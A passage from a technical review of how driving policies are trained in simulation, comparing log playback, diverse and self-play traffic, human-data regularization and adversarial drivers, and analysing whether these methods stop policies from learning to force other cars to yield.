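A developer can also combine log playback, in which other cars never yield, with IDM cars, which always do. Under Tang's rewards, forcing its way in loses on average for the policy if more than one episode in six uses playback. But the policy may learn to tell which kind of car it faces by edging over slightly and watching for a response. It would then drive carefully among recorded cars and force its way in wherever the other car reacts. Since most human drivers react at least a little, the policy might treat them like IDM cars.

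In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switch between playback and reactive behavior within a single encounter. They started with 2,843 cases in which a safety driver took over from a robotaxi in Beijing or Guangzhou. From these they rebuilt 100 cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cut in sharply. They then retrained a policy on fewer than 5 percent of the cases and tested it on all of them.

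The method first finds when another road user did something unexpected. A prediction network trained on the policy's own history generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01 percent, the method marks that moment as the start of the unusual behavior. In some training episodes, that road user follows the recording up to this moment and then becomes reactive, so the danger usually doesn't recur. In others, that road user repeats the dangerous move and becomes reactive only afterward. Road users who did nothing unusual follow their recordings throughout.

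| Training method | Crossing: collided (%) | Crossing: got stuck (%) | Cut-in: collided (%) | Cut-in: got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playback only | 45 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Mix, switching at a random moment | 12 | 39 | 35 | 15 |
| Mix, switching at the detected moment | 0 | 18 | 6 | 13 |

The mix helped most when the switch was well timed. When the switch was random, the policy often got stuck, so it completed fewer runs than the policy trained on playback alone (49 and 50 percent, compared with 55 and 58 percent). Even the best version was more hesitant than the playback-trained policy.

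This method could prevent free-riding, because a cyclist repeating a recorded dash across the road can't brake to avoid a collision, so the ego vehicle has to respond. The results provide little evidence about forcing, since someone else creates the danger in both kinds of case. The policy trained on playback alone also had fewer than five recordings of each kind to learn from, and Zhou and colleagues think it overfitted to them. With thousands of recordings, playback alone might have done better.

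### Rewarding drivers for being different

Choosing every driver's settings by hand is laborious, so some researchers train the simulated drivers to differ from one another. Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, train several policies at once at a simulated intersection and give each one the reward

$$r + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi')\right]$$

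The first term is the ordinary reward for driving. The second grows as the policy's action choices differ more from those of the other policies $\pi'$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The method saves many versions of each policy during training and discards those with a low success rate. It picks one of the rest at random, then repeatedly adds the version whose trajectories are furthest from those of the versions already chosen.

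The success threshold keeps out bad drivers, who make poor training partners, as Jiang and colleagues found with cars that steer at random. But it might also remove drivers who hold their course when another car cuts in, if this makes them crash. Differences in trajectory are also only a rough guide to differences in yielding. Two drivers who take very different paths through an intersection may both brake when another car forces a turn, while a driver who yields to that car may end up only a few meters from where one who doesn't yield would be.

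Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, measure differences in behavior more directly. Their policy is a large network that takes camera images and a description of the scene as input and plans a path for the ego vehicle. During training, the network also predicts how the scene will develop, with eight different planners available to control the nearby cars. The reward for diversity is

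$$D = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\lVert \Gamma(\tau_i)-\Gamma(\tau_j)\right\rVert_1$$

where $N$ is the number of planners for the nearby cars and $\Gamma(\tau_i)$ summarizes the trajectory of planner $i$ in a few numbers. These include average acceleration, jerkiness, the shortest time to a collision and the timing of lane changes. A population with both early and late brakers would score well.

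MAPLE was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. When different cars used different planners, adding the diversity reward raised the driving score from 83.4 to 85.2 and the share of successful routes from 66.9 to 67.5 percent, or about one more route. The version of MAPLE closest to these tests succeeded in 46.3 percent of merging scenarios, while a competing method trained on static recordings succeeded in 63.8 percent. Diverse partners may have helped overall, but the evidence that they improved negotiation in merges is weak.

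The reward could also encourage free-riding, even in a diverse population. Yasarla and colleagues add the rewards of the ego vehicle and the nearby cars into a single total, and subtract a penalty whenever any of them collides. A nearby car that refuses to yield and causes a crash lowers this total for everyone. All the planners therefore have an incentive to help the ego vehicle avoid crashes, even if they brake or change lanes differently.

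Human drivers can also supply the variety. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty et al., 2026) recorded 15 people in a driving simulator. They drove each of their routes three times, with instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. The driving model looks up similar moments in the recordings for the chosen style and imitates them. Its average speed was 19.8 percent higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one. The paper tested each style as the ego vehicle, not as traffic for training another policy. The difference in speed also doesn't measure how often each style yields.

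### Tang's three stages of self-play

In self-play, the population can grow as the policy learns. Tang tested this in a merge where cars from both sides want to change places, so drivers constantly have to settle who goes first. To prevent the "ultra aggressive" driving he expected from training among IDM cars that always yield, he added earlier versions of the policy to the traffic, in three stages:

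1. The policy trains among IDM cars only.
2. It trains among 30 percent IDM cars, 30 percent copies of the stage 1 policy and 40 percent copies of its current self.
3. It trains among 10 percent IDM cars, 20 percent stage 1 copies, 30 percent stage 2 copies and 40 percent copies of its current self.

The whole training took about 10 million steps, or 278 hours of driving. Tang then tested each policy in 250 runs per traffic mix. The table gives the percentage of successful merges, with the percentage of collisions in parentheses:

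| Driver tested | IDM cars only | Half IDM, half stage 1 | Stage 2 mix | Stage 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 62.8 (0.8) | – | – | – |
| Stage 1 policy | 94.8 (4.0) | 77.2 (12.4) | – | – |
| Stage 2 policy | 96.0 (3.6) | 91.2 (4.4) | 95.2 (3.2) | – |
| Stage 3 policy | 93.2 (6.0) | 94.8 (4.8) | 95.2 (4.4) | 98.2 (1.4) |

Tang reports that successful merges rose from 63 to over 98 percent, but these figures compare different drivers in different traffic. The 63 percent is for rule-based IDM drivers among other IDM cars, and the 98 percent is for the final policy in its own training mix. Among IDM cars only, the final policy succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs, no better than the stage 1 policy. Most of the improvement over the IDM drivers thus came from reinforcement learning in the first stage, before self-play began. In the same traffic, the learned policies merged more often than the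 IDM drivers but had more collisions, since the IDM drivers failed mostly by missing their exit and rarely by crashing.

The stage 1 policy is better evidence for self-play. When copies of it replaced half of the IDM cars, its success rate dropped by 17.6 points and its collision rate tripled. The stage 2 policy's collision rate rose by only 0.8 points after the same change, so the new traffic wasn't much harder for every policy. This would be expected if the stage 1 policy had learned to push in and then met other cars that did the same. Tang calls the stage 1 result severe overfitting. But he doesn't break down the collisions by who caused them, so they could also come from some other habit that works only among IDM cars.

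Self-play therefore made the policy much less dependent on IDM cars. It is unclear whether self-play made the policy less dependent on familiar drivers in general, because every test used drivers that the final policy had trained with.

### Self-play at scale

Later projects trained for far longer. GIGAFLOW, which the Apple team described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents (collisions or leaving the road) in a long self-play test, according to Sisask and colleagues. The other cars were also copies of the policy, so the figure mostly shows how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

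*SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's variety comes mainly from extra inputs to one shared network. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, use the same technique. Each simulated car gets its own random reward settings and receives them as inputs. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and a collision at speed $v$ costs $C(1+0.1v)$, with $C$ drawn between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, and ignoring later rewards, the break-even yield probability is

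$$p^* = \frac{2C}{2C+0.25}$$

This is 0.89 for a car with $C=1$ but only 0.44 for one with $C=0.1$. A single network can therefore produce some drivers who force their way in only when other cars almost always yield, and others who do so even when other cars usually refuse.

The reckless drivers, those with $C$ below 0.1, had the intended effect. They were involved in 49 percent of collisions late in training, although only about 19 percent of pairs of cars include one. When one car was reckless, it made little difference how careful the other was. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver has limited ability to avoid a collision without the other driver's help. A policy trained in this population regularly encounters drivers who don't protect it, which should reduce free-riding.

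Driver types are hard to recognize in this population because each car has access to its own settings but not to those of other cars. One of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained, a Transformer, takes only the current moment as input. It has no record that the car beside it didn't yield two seconds ago, so it has to tell drivers apart by their current speed and position.

The Transformer policy had trained on 57 years of simulated driving. On three sets of CARLA routes, it was involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles, roughly as many as GIGAFLOW:

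| Type of collision | Number |
|---|---|
| Sideswipe | 5 |
| Driving in the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle | 3 |
| Another car ran into the back of the ego vehicle | 3 |
| Failing to yield at a four-way stop | 2 |
| Another car drove into oncoming traffic | 1 |
| The cars already overlapped at the start | 1 |

In another common failure, the ego vehicle pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither made way for the other. Copies of the policy might have resolved the standoff, but the rule-based CARLA cars didn't. Such standoffs, together with stops in the middle of tight turns, left the ego vehicle blocked in 17 percent of the scenarios.

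Sisask and colleagues also tested the policies in Waymax, among IDM cars. The Transformer policy collided in 2.2 percent of scenes, compared with 0.43 percent for GIGAFLOW. They examined 56 failures. In 11 percent of them, or about six, the ego vehicle entered another car's lane and was hit from the side or behind. In another 14 percent, it ran into a car that had braked. A fifth of the failures happened because a car appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle, which no policy could have prevented.

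The researchers conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. The six lane-entry failures fit this explanation, since a copy of the policy might have made room, whereas an IDM car ignores a vehicle beside it. If so, the failures would come from exploits that the policies learned in self-play and that IDM cars exposed, the reverse of what happened to Tang's stage 1 policy. But these six are a small share of the failures, and many of the others come from driving too close to the edge of the road.

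In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents on 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on another 10,000. On average, 0.44 percent of the cars in a test scene collided and 0.31 percent left the road. Excluding parked cars and others that start next to their goals, the rates were 0.5 and 0.6 percent. About one scene in eleven contained at least one failure, and the researchers estimate a crash roughly every 30 minutes of driving.

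These tests measure performance on new roads but not among new drivers, because the same policy controls all the moving cars. The reward can also favor crashing over waiting. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, and it can continue after a crash. A car that collides once and still reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, while one that waits until time runs out scores 0. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive within the nine seconds allowed, which led to more collisions. They also say it is unclear how closely their cars resemble real road users.

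### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play may settle on rules that work among copies of a policy but not with people, however large the population. In the merging game described earlier, two equilibria avoid all collisions, and they differ only in which driver gives way. Copies of a policy can learn either one and earn the same return. If they learn one and people use the other, the policy and a human driver will both go at once or both wait.

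The policy from Tartu seems to have learned such a convention. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if both kept their speed. None of the scenes ended in a collision, but in 59 percent of them the car on the main road yielded. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, which car went first changed in only one scene. The copies were using some other rule, perhaps based on speed and distance. A human driver on the main road would expect an ego vehicle on the side road to wait.

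A developer could fix this particular problem with a penalty for failing to yield, but Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to tell whether a car has yielded at such a line. Many conventions that matter in a merge, such as how long to signal before moving over, aren't written down.

A varied population helps here only if its drivers follow different conventions. GIGAFLOW trains one network to drive all its cars, so even its aggressive and cautious drivers may agree on who goes first at a junction. Networks trained separately could develop different conventions, but some might still agree by chance, and none would necessarily match the human convention.

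### Anchoring self-play to human data

Recordings of human driving can tell the policy which convention people use. In general form, a human-regularized policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,h(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $h$ is a model of what people do in situation $s$. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from human behavior, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

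Suppose people on a side road yield in 90 percent of cases. A policy that always yields there incurs a penalty of $-\lambda\ln 0.9$, or about $0.11\lambda$, and one that never yields incurs $2.30\lambda$. If both conventions earn the same reward, even a tiny $\lambda$ makes the human one better. But if pushing in earns 100 points more than yielding because the training partners always brake, $\lambda$ has to be above about 46 to overcome the exploit. A developer who sets $\lambda$ just high enough to produce the right conventions may leave profitable exploits in place.

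Anchoring the policy to human data can also reduce that gain. The other cars are copies of the policy, so they too become more like human drivers and may yield less reliably than before. This works only where the data show how people respond.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) applied this idea to driving. According to *SPACeR* (2025), the method adds a small amount of human demonstration data to self-play to make the policy more humanlike. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model trained on recordings to reward the policy for humanlike driving while it trains among copies of itself, and reports that the resulting policies are competitive with the best imitation-based ones.

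Training may need very little human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combined about 60 years of simulated self-play with 30 minutes of human driving, or 0.04 percent of Waymo's training set. The resulting policies coordinated much better with stand-ins for human drivers than policies trained without human data. According to the paper, plain self-play can lead to effective but "alien" strategies. In its example, a policy trained without human data drives aggressively through narrow gaps, while one trained with it waits for others to pass.

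That result is promising because driving through narrow gaps is the kind of behavior that forcing other drivers to yield produces. But the stand-ins were also simulated. If they yield more often than people do when a car pushes in, the test will miss any exploit that depends on the extra yielding.

*TerraZero* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that imitation keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded driving. This matters most in emergencies, where the best response may be one that hardly any recorded driver needed. Relying less on imitation could let the policy find that response, but it could also let the policy learn to exploit the simulated drivers.

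Like any model learned from ordinary recordings, $h$ is also least reliable in forced merges, where the policy depends on it most. If 30 minutes of ordinary driving can change a policy's conventions, a similar amount of more relevant data might make $h$ more reliable there. Thirty minutes is enough for 360 five-second recordings of merges, though some would have to show drivers who didn't yield.

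## Training against adversarial drivers

In the mostly polite population described earlier, forcing a merge gains 34 points on average, even though one driver in twenty yields with a probability of only 0.1. Adversarial training judges a policy by its worst result instead, so that common drivers can't outweigh rare ones. For a set of drivers $\mathcal{M}$, it looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\; J(\pi,\mu)$$

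With Tang's rewards, forcing earns −440 on average with the stubborn driver, while waiting earns 0 with every driver. The best policy therefore never forces its way in, however rare stubborn drivers are, and it waits forever if the lane is full and no gap opens.

Learning to tell drivers apart doesn't help under this objective. A policy that forces only polite drivers to yield gains 70 points with them and 0 with the rest. Its worst result is still 0, the same as for a policy that never merges.

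### Between the average and the worst case

A developer can compromise by averaging over only the worst fraction of drivers. The usual name for this is conditional value at risk. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_{\alpha}(\rho)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy's average return in one version of the simulated world, such as one type of driver. $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the cutoff for the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For a policy that forces every merge in the mostly polite population, it gives:

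| Fraction of drivers counted | Average gain from forcing |
|---|---|
| All | +34 |
| Worst 50% | −2 |
| Worst 10% | −290 |
| Worst 5% | −440 |

Forcing stops paying once the fraction falls to about 51 percent.

### A second learner as the adversary

Pinto and colleagues use a second learner, the adversary, to find the worst cases for the policy to train on. The adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the policy's reward. The policy trains for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains while the policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep training because the policy could overfit to the actions of an adversary that never changed.

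The researchers tested adversarial training on five simulated robots, not on cars. The adversary pushed on a walking robot's feet, for example. The best adversarially trained policies scored 5,444 with a running robot and 5,854 with the walking robot, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. With the other three robots, the scores were equal or slightly lower. The adversarially trained policies also coped better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction, and when they trained a new adversary against the finished policy, though it was the same kind of adversary as the original.

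The adversary's strength plays the role of $\alpha$. At zero strength, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the adversary is too strong, the policy may never complete the task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that the adversary can also learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

### Several adversaries instead of one

A policy trained against a single adversary may learn to resist only one kind of attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. In traffic, a policy whose only adversary closes gaps from behind might not learn to respond when the car ahead brakes.

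The researchers trained policies against one, three or five adversaries, drawing one at random for each run. Each adversary learned only from the runs it was drawn for. They then swapped adversaries between separately trained policies. Policies trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries trained with other policies. Policies trained with three did about as well against unfamiliar adversaries as against their own.

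The training adversaries could only add to the robot's motor commands. A further test instead changed the friction of individual body parts, which no policy had encountered in training. The average rewards were:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
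| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one for every robot, though only slightly for the ant. Randomly varying the physics, with no adversary, worked best for two robots and worst for the third, where the policy had specialized in low friction and did worse over the rest of the range. The hopper's results declined with more than three adversaries, perhaps because each one got less training.

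### Recorded traffic altered to cause collisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, brought adversarial training to recorded traffic. They used 500 complex scenes from Waymo's recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing, in the open-source simulator MetaDrive. In each training scene, one car becomes the attacker:

1. A prediction network proposes 32 trajectories for that car over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
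2. The program compares them with the ego vehicle's last five drives through the same scene and checks which would have collided.
3. It picks the trajectory with the highest score and replays it while the policy drives.
4. The policy learns from the run, and the new drive joins the stored ones.

The score of trajectory $i$ is

$$P_i \sum_{j} P_j\,\beta^{k_{ij}}$$

where $P_i$ is its probability according to the network, $P_j$ is the weight of the ego vehicle's stored drive $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is the time step at which the two would first collide. The factor $\beta = 0.99$ favors early collisions, and drives without a collision add nothing. Leaving that factor aside, a trajectory with probability 0.2 that would have hit one of five equally weighted drives scores the same as one with probability 0.04 that would have hit all five. The method therefore prefers dangerous driving that the network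 also considers fairly likely.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch in four kinds of traffic and tested them in recorded traffic and in traffic that CAT had altered:

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded (%) | Route completed, recorded (%) | Crashes, altered (%) | Route completed, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.89 | 72.91 | 43.33 | 63.48 |
| Attacks from fixed rules | 15.61 | 62.42 | 30.31 | 56.68 |
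| Attacks prepared before training | 17.15 | 68.89 | 36.96 | 63.48 |
| CAT, updated during training | 13.43 | 72.47 | 28.15 | 67.62 |

The results in recorded traffic are more convincing than those in altered traffic, because the recorded traffic contained no attacks and the altered traffic came from the same generator that CAT's policies had trained with. CAT reduced crashes by about a third with almost no loss of progress.

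As in log playback, the attacker never reacts, so the policy can't learn to force it to yield. The reward itself does little to discourage forcing. By default, MetaDrive gives one point per meter of progress and deducts one point for hitting another vehicle. Suppose 50 m of the route remain, a crash ends the run, and waiting earns nothing. Forcing then earns more on average than waiting if the other driver yields more than once in 51 attempts. If some cars in training do yield, this reward favors policies that exploit them.

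### Crashes that no policy could avoid

An adversary rewarded for every crash may leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid one. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that the driving policy then receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action is better. Training may collapse or produce an overly conservative policy.

Tang's rewards show how timidity can arise. Suppose a policy waits for a long gap and then merges carefully, but in a share $u$ of episodes the adversary speeds up and rams it. The average return is

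$$100(1-u) - 500u = 100 - 600u$$

which is negative if $u$ is above one in six, so the policy does better by never merging. A driver who simply holds her speed has a different effect. The careful merge still succeeds, and only the forced one crashes. An adversary that can only refuse to yield therefore teaches the policy not to force its way in, while one that can also ram it may teach it not to merge at all.

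The fixed-rule attacks in CAT's comparison seem to have had the second effect. They routed the other car through points on the ego vehicle's path to leave the ego vehicle less room. The policy trained against them crashed less, but it completed about 10 percentage points less of its route, even in ordinary recorded traffic.

### Limits on what the adversary can do

The simplest remedy is to limit the adversary's power. In their robot tests, Vinitsky and colleagues capped the adversary's commands at a quarter of the strength of the policy's. *Taming the Adversary* measures the harm disturbances do relative to their size, so a large push doesn't count for more just because it is large.

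For a car, a limit on behavior may be more useful than one on force. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary that succeeds only if it makes other cars crash while staying safe itself, which rules out ramming. The other cars used adaptive cruise control, with MOBIL for lane changes. On a multi-lane road, the adversary found about 155 failures in 1,000 samples, compared with 118 for a method that samples possible attacks and concentrates on the promising ones. In a single-lane line of cars, it found 104, compared with 528. The study doesn't retrain the cars that fail. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of specification during training, and writes the adversary's goal in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time.

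### Staying close to recorded driving

A developer can also penalize the adversary for unusual driving. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this in a system called ADV-0. It starts from a model of recorded traffic and changes the probability of each trajectory $Y$ to

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\; e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

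Trajectories that the policy handles badly become more common, but those that are very rare in the traffic model remain fairly rare. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, the adversary always picks the worst case, and when it is high, the adversary hardly changes the traffic. In the paper's tests, very low temperatures made the attacks too hard for the policy early in training, high ones made them too weak, and a moderate one worked best.

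When the policy forces every merge in the mostly polite population and $\tau = 200$, the formula raises the share of stubborn drivers from 5 to 38 percent. Forcing then goes from a gain of 34 points to a loss of about 142. But once the policy waits for everyone, its return is 0 with every driver, so the population goes back to its original mix and forcing produces a gain again. The paper proves that training converges to an equilibrium if both sides update exactly, but real training only approximates exact updates.

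ADV-0 uses the policy's whole reward, so its attacks can also make the ego vehicle stall at an intersection without a crash. The paper trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, and tested them in five kinds of traffic. The table gives the average crash rates in percent:

| Tested among | Trained with ADV-0 | Trained with CAT | Trained with heuristic attacks | Trained with recordings |
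|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 15.9 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| ADV-0 attacks | 28.9 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| CAT attacks | 27.1 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| SAGE attacks | 26.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Heuristic attacks | 21.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 |

No policy had trained with SAGE, another attack generator, so that row is a true cross-evaluation. All three kinds of adversarial training reduced crashes against SAGE, and ADV-0 reduced them most.

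These averages barely support the paper's conclusion that other methods often do well against their own attacks but get worse against new ones. Policies trained with CAT crashed slightly less often under SAGE attacks than under CAT's own, and about 4 points more often than ADV-0's policies under every type of attack. The measure $D$ from the Waymax comparison is only 0.1 points for ADV-0 and CAT. ADV-0's policies therefore seem better at avoiding crashes in general, rather than less dependent on a familiar adversary.

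The paper also derives a lower limit on performance in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}]}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the adversary has moved from the traffic model, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the limit guarantees nothing. The limit also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is doubtful in forced merges.

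### Counting only avoidable failures

Plausible driving can still cause an unavoidable crash, for example when another driver rear-ends the ego vehicle from a blind spot. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier methods assume the developer has chosen a sensible range of disturbances. It aims for a policy that works in the real environment even if the adversary can choose unrealistically hard cases.

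Mei and colleagues check each altered scene with an expert driver that follows fixed rules. The scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route. They then train the attack generator on pairs of trajectories, one solvable and one not, so that it produces more solvable ones.

The expert knows in advance where every other car will go, so it can start moving away before a car swerves, while the policy can react only after the swerve begins. Some scenes may therefore pass the check even though no driver without that advance knowledge could avoid the crash. Others may fail only because the expert's rules are too simple.

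The training set mixes these attacks with ordinary recordings. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and training favors scenes where that likelihood is low. This concentrates practice on the policy's weaknesses, but if the set includes an unsolvable scene, training may select it repeatedly because the policy never succeeds. Mei and colleagues report that their method needed up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than baseline methods, and that the resulting policy had fewer collisions and completed more of the route in both normal and adversarial traffic.

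Another approach is to reward the adversary for the policy's regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\mu) - J(\pi,\mu)$$

An unavoidable crash has a regret of 0, so the adversary gains nothing by causing one. With Tang's rewards, forcing the other driver to yield has a regret of 440 with the stubborn driver, and waiting has a regret of 70 with the polite one. A policy that recognizes both drivers and forces only the polite one has no regret with either. The regret objective therefore rewards telling drivers apart, which the worst-case objective doesn't. Nobody knows the best achievable return in a complicated scene, so a developer has to estimate it with another policy, and the estimate is limited by how well that policy drives.

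### How the mix of scenes changes the policy

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested different mixes of training scenes rather than deciding in advance how dangerous training should be. They started with 400 scenes from Waymo's recordings and generated variants, including 658 with CAT. In each of 12 generations, they trained ten candidate policies for 25,000 steps, each on a different mix, and kept those that drove best afterward. The next generation inherited these policies and their mixes.

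After one generation, three policies with the same starting point behaved differently in the same test scene. The policy trained in the densest and fastest traffic, with the smallest safety margins, accepted a narrow gap and collided. Another avoided the conflict but steered off the road. The third, trained in slow, smooth traffic with larger margins, slowed early and completed the scene.

The first outcome is what one would expect if the policy had learned to force its way in by training in crowded traffic. Ye and colleagues suggest that frequent exposure to dense traffic with little room to yield may have contributed, but they caution that these cases do not establish that any single factor had a causal effect. The mixes differed in several ways at once, and the comparison shows only one scene.

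The most successful mixes did not become steadily more dangerous. They moved from dense traffic with short gaps to smooth driving, then to fast interactions, difficult road layouts and finally calmer traffic with larger margins. Ye and colleagues turned this sequence into a fixed training plan and compared it with three other methods, using five training runs for each:

| Training | Waymo collisions (%) | nuScenes collisions (%) | nuScenes off-road (%) | Overall score |
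|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 18.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 78.6 |
| Easy to hard | 15.2 | 22.9 | 9.2 | 79.8 |
| CAT | 16.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 80.1 |
| Evolved plan | 13.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 82.7 |

The policy trained with the evolved plan had the fewest collisions in Waymo's scenes. In the nuScenes scenes, it collided about as often as the policy trained on recordings and improved most clearly at staying on the road, so its better scores there are not evidence that it had learned to deal with other drivers. Finding the plan took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as training a policy with it once.

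### Whether the exploit moves to the adversary

Adversarial training removes an exploit if the adversary doesn't respond in the way the exploit depends on. But the policy can also overfit to the adversary's behavior. The clearest evidence comes from Vinitsky and colleagues, who swapped adversaries and found that policies that had learned to handle one failed against others that were equally feasible.

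CAT's attacker is also predictable. Each scene has only one, and it aims for places where the ego vehicle drove in earlier runs. A policy could learn to avoid it by driving differently from before, which wouldn't help against a person who drifts into its lane by accident. It could also learn to drive less cautiously once the attack is over. Nobody has shown that policies trained with CAT do either.

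Mixing adversarial with ordinary episodes could preserve the original exploit, just as mixing playback with IDM cars could. If the adversary reveals itself by swerving early, the policy can learn to be careful only around that car. The adversary would be harder to recognize if it drove normally and refused to yield only after the ego vehicle had committed to a merge.

Retraining the adversary makes its behavior less predictable. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the driving policy and training the adversary on an unprotected left turn in SUMO, to keep the policy from overfitting to fixed attacks. *VILTA* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets both images and text, to create new attacks during training. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), the adversary adapted to the policy it faced, mostly causing side collisions with a planner that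 rigidly follows its lane but using a wider range of maneuvers against an IDM car. The paper also fine-tuned the lane-following planner against the adversary and tested it on separate scenes. This checks whether the planner depends on particular scenes, but the test used the same kind of adversary as the training.

ADV-0's test with SAGE is better evidence because the attacks came from a generator that no policy had trained with. ADV-0 also tested policies in dangerous or unusual situations selected from Waymo's recordings. When the other cars could react, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for CAT's and 90 percent for those trained on recordings. When the other cars couldn't react, the figures fell to 61, 75 and 85 percent. This drop doesn't rule out that the policies relied on other cars to brake. A near miss here is a close approach without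 a collision, so the count may have fallen because some near misses became crashes.

None of these studies tested its policies among human drivers or separately counted crashes that followed forced merges. A lower overall crash rate could mean either that a policy has stopped forcing merges or that it has become better at avoiding cars that swerve toward it while still relying on the driver behind to brake.
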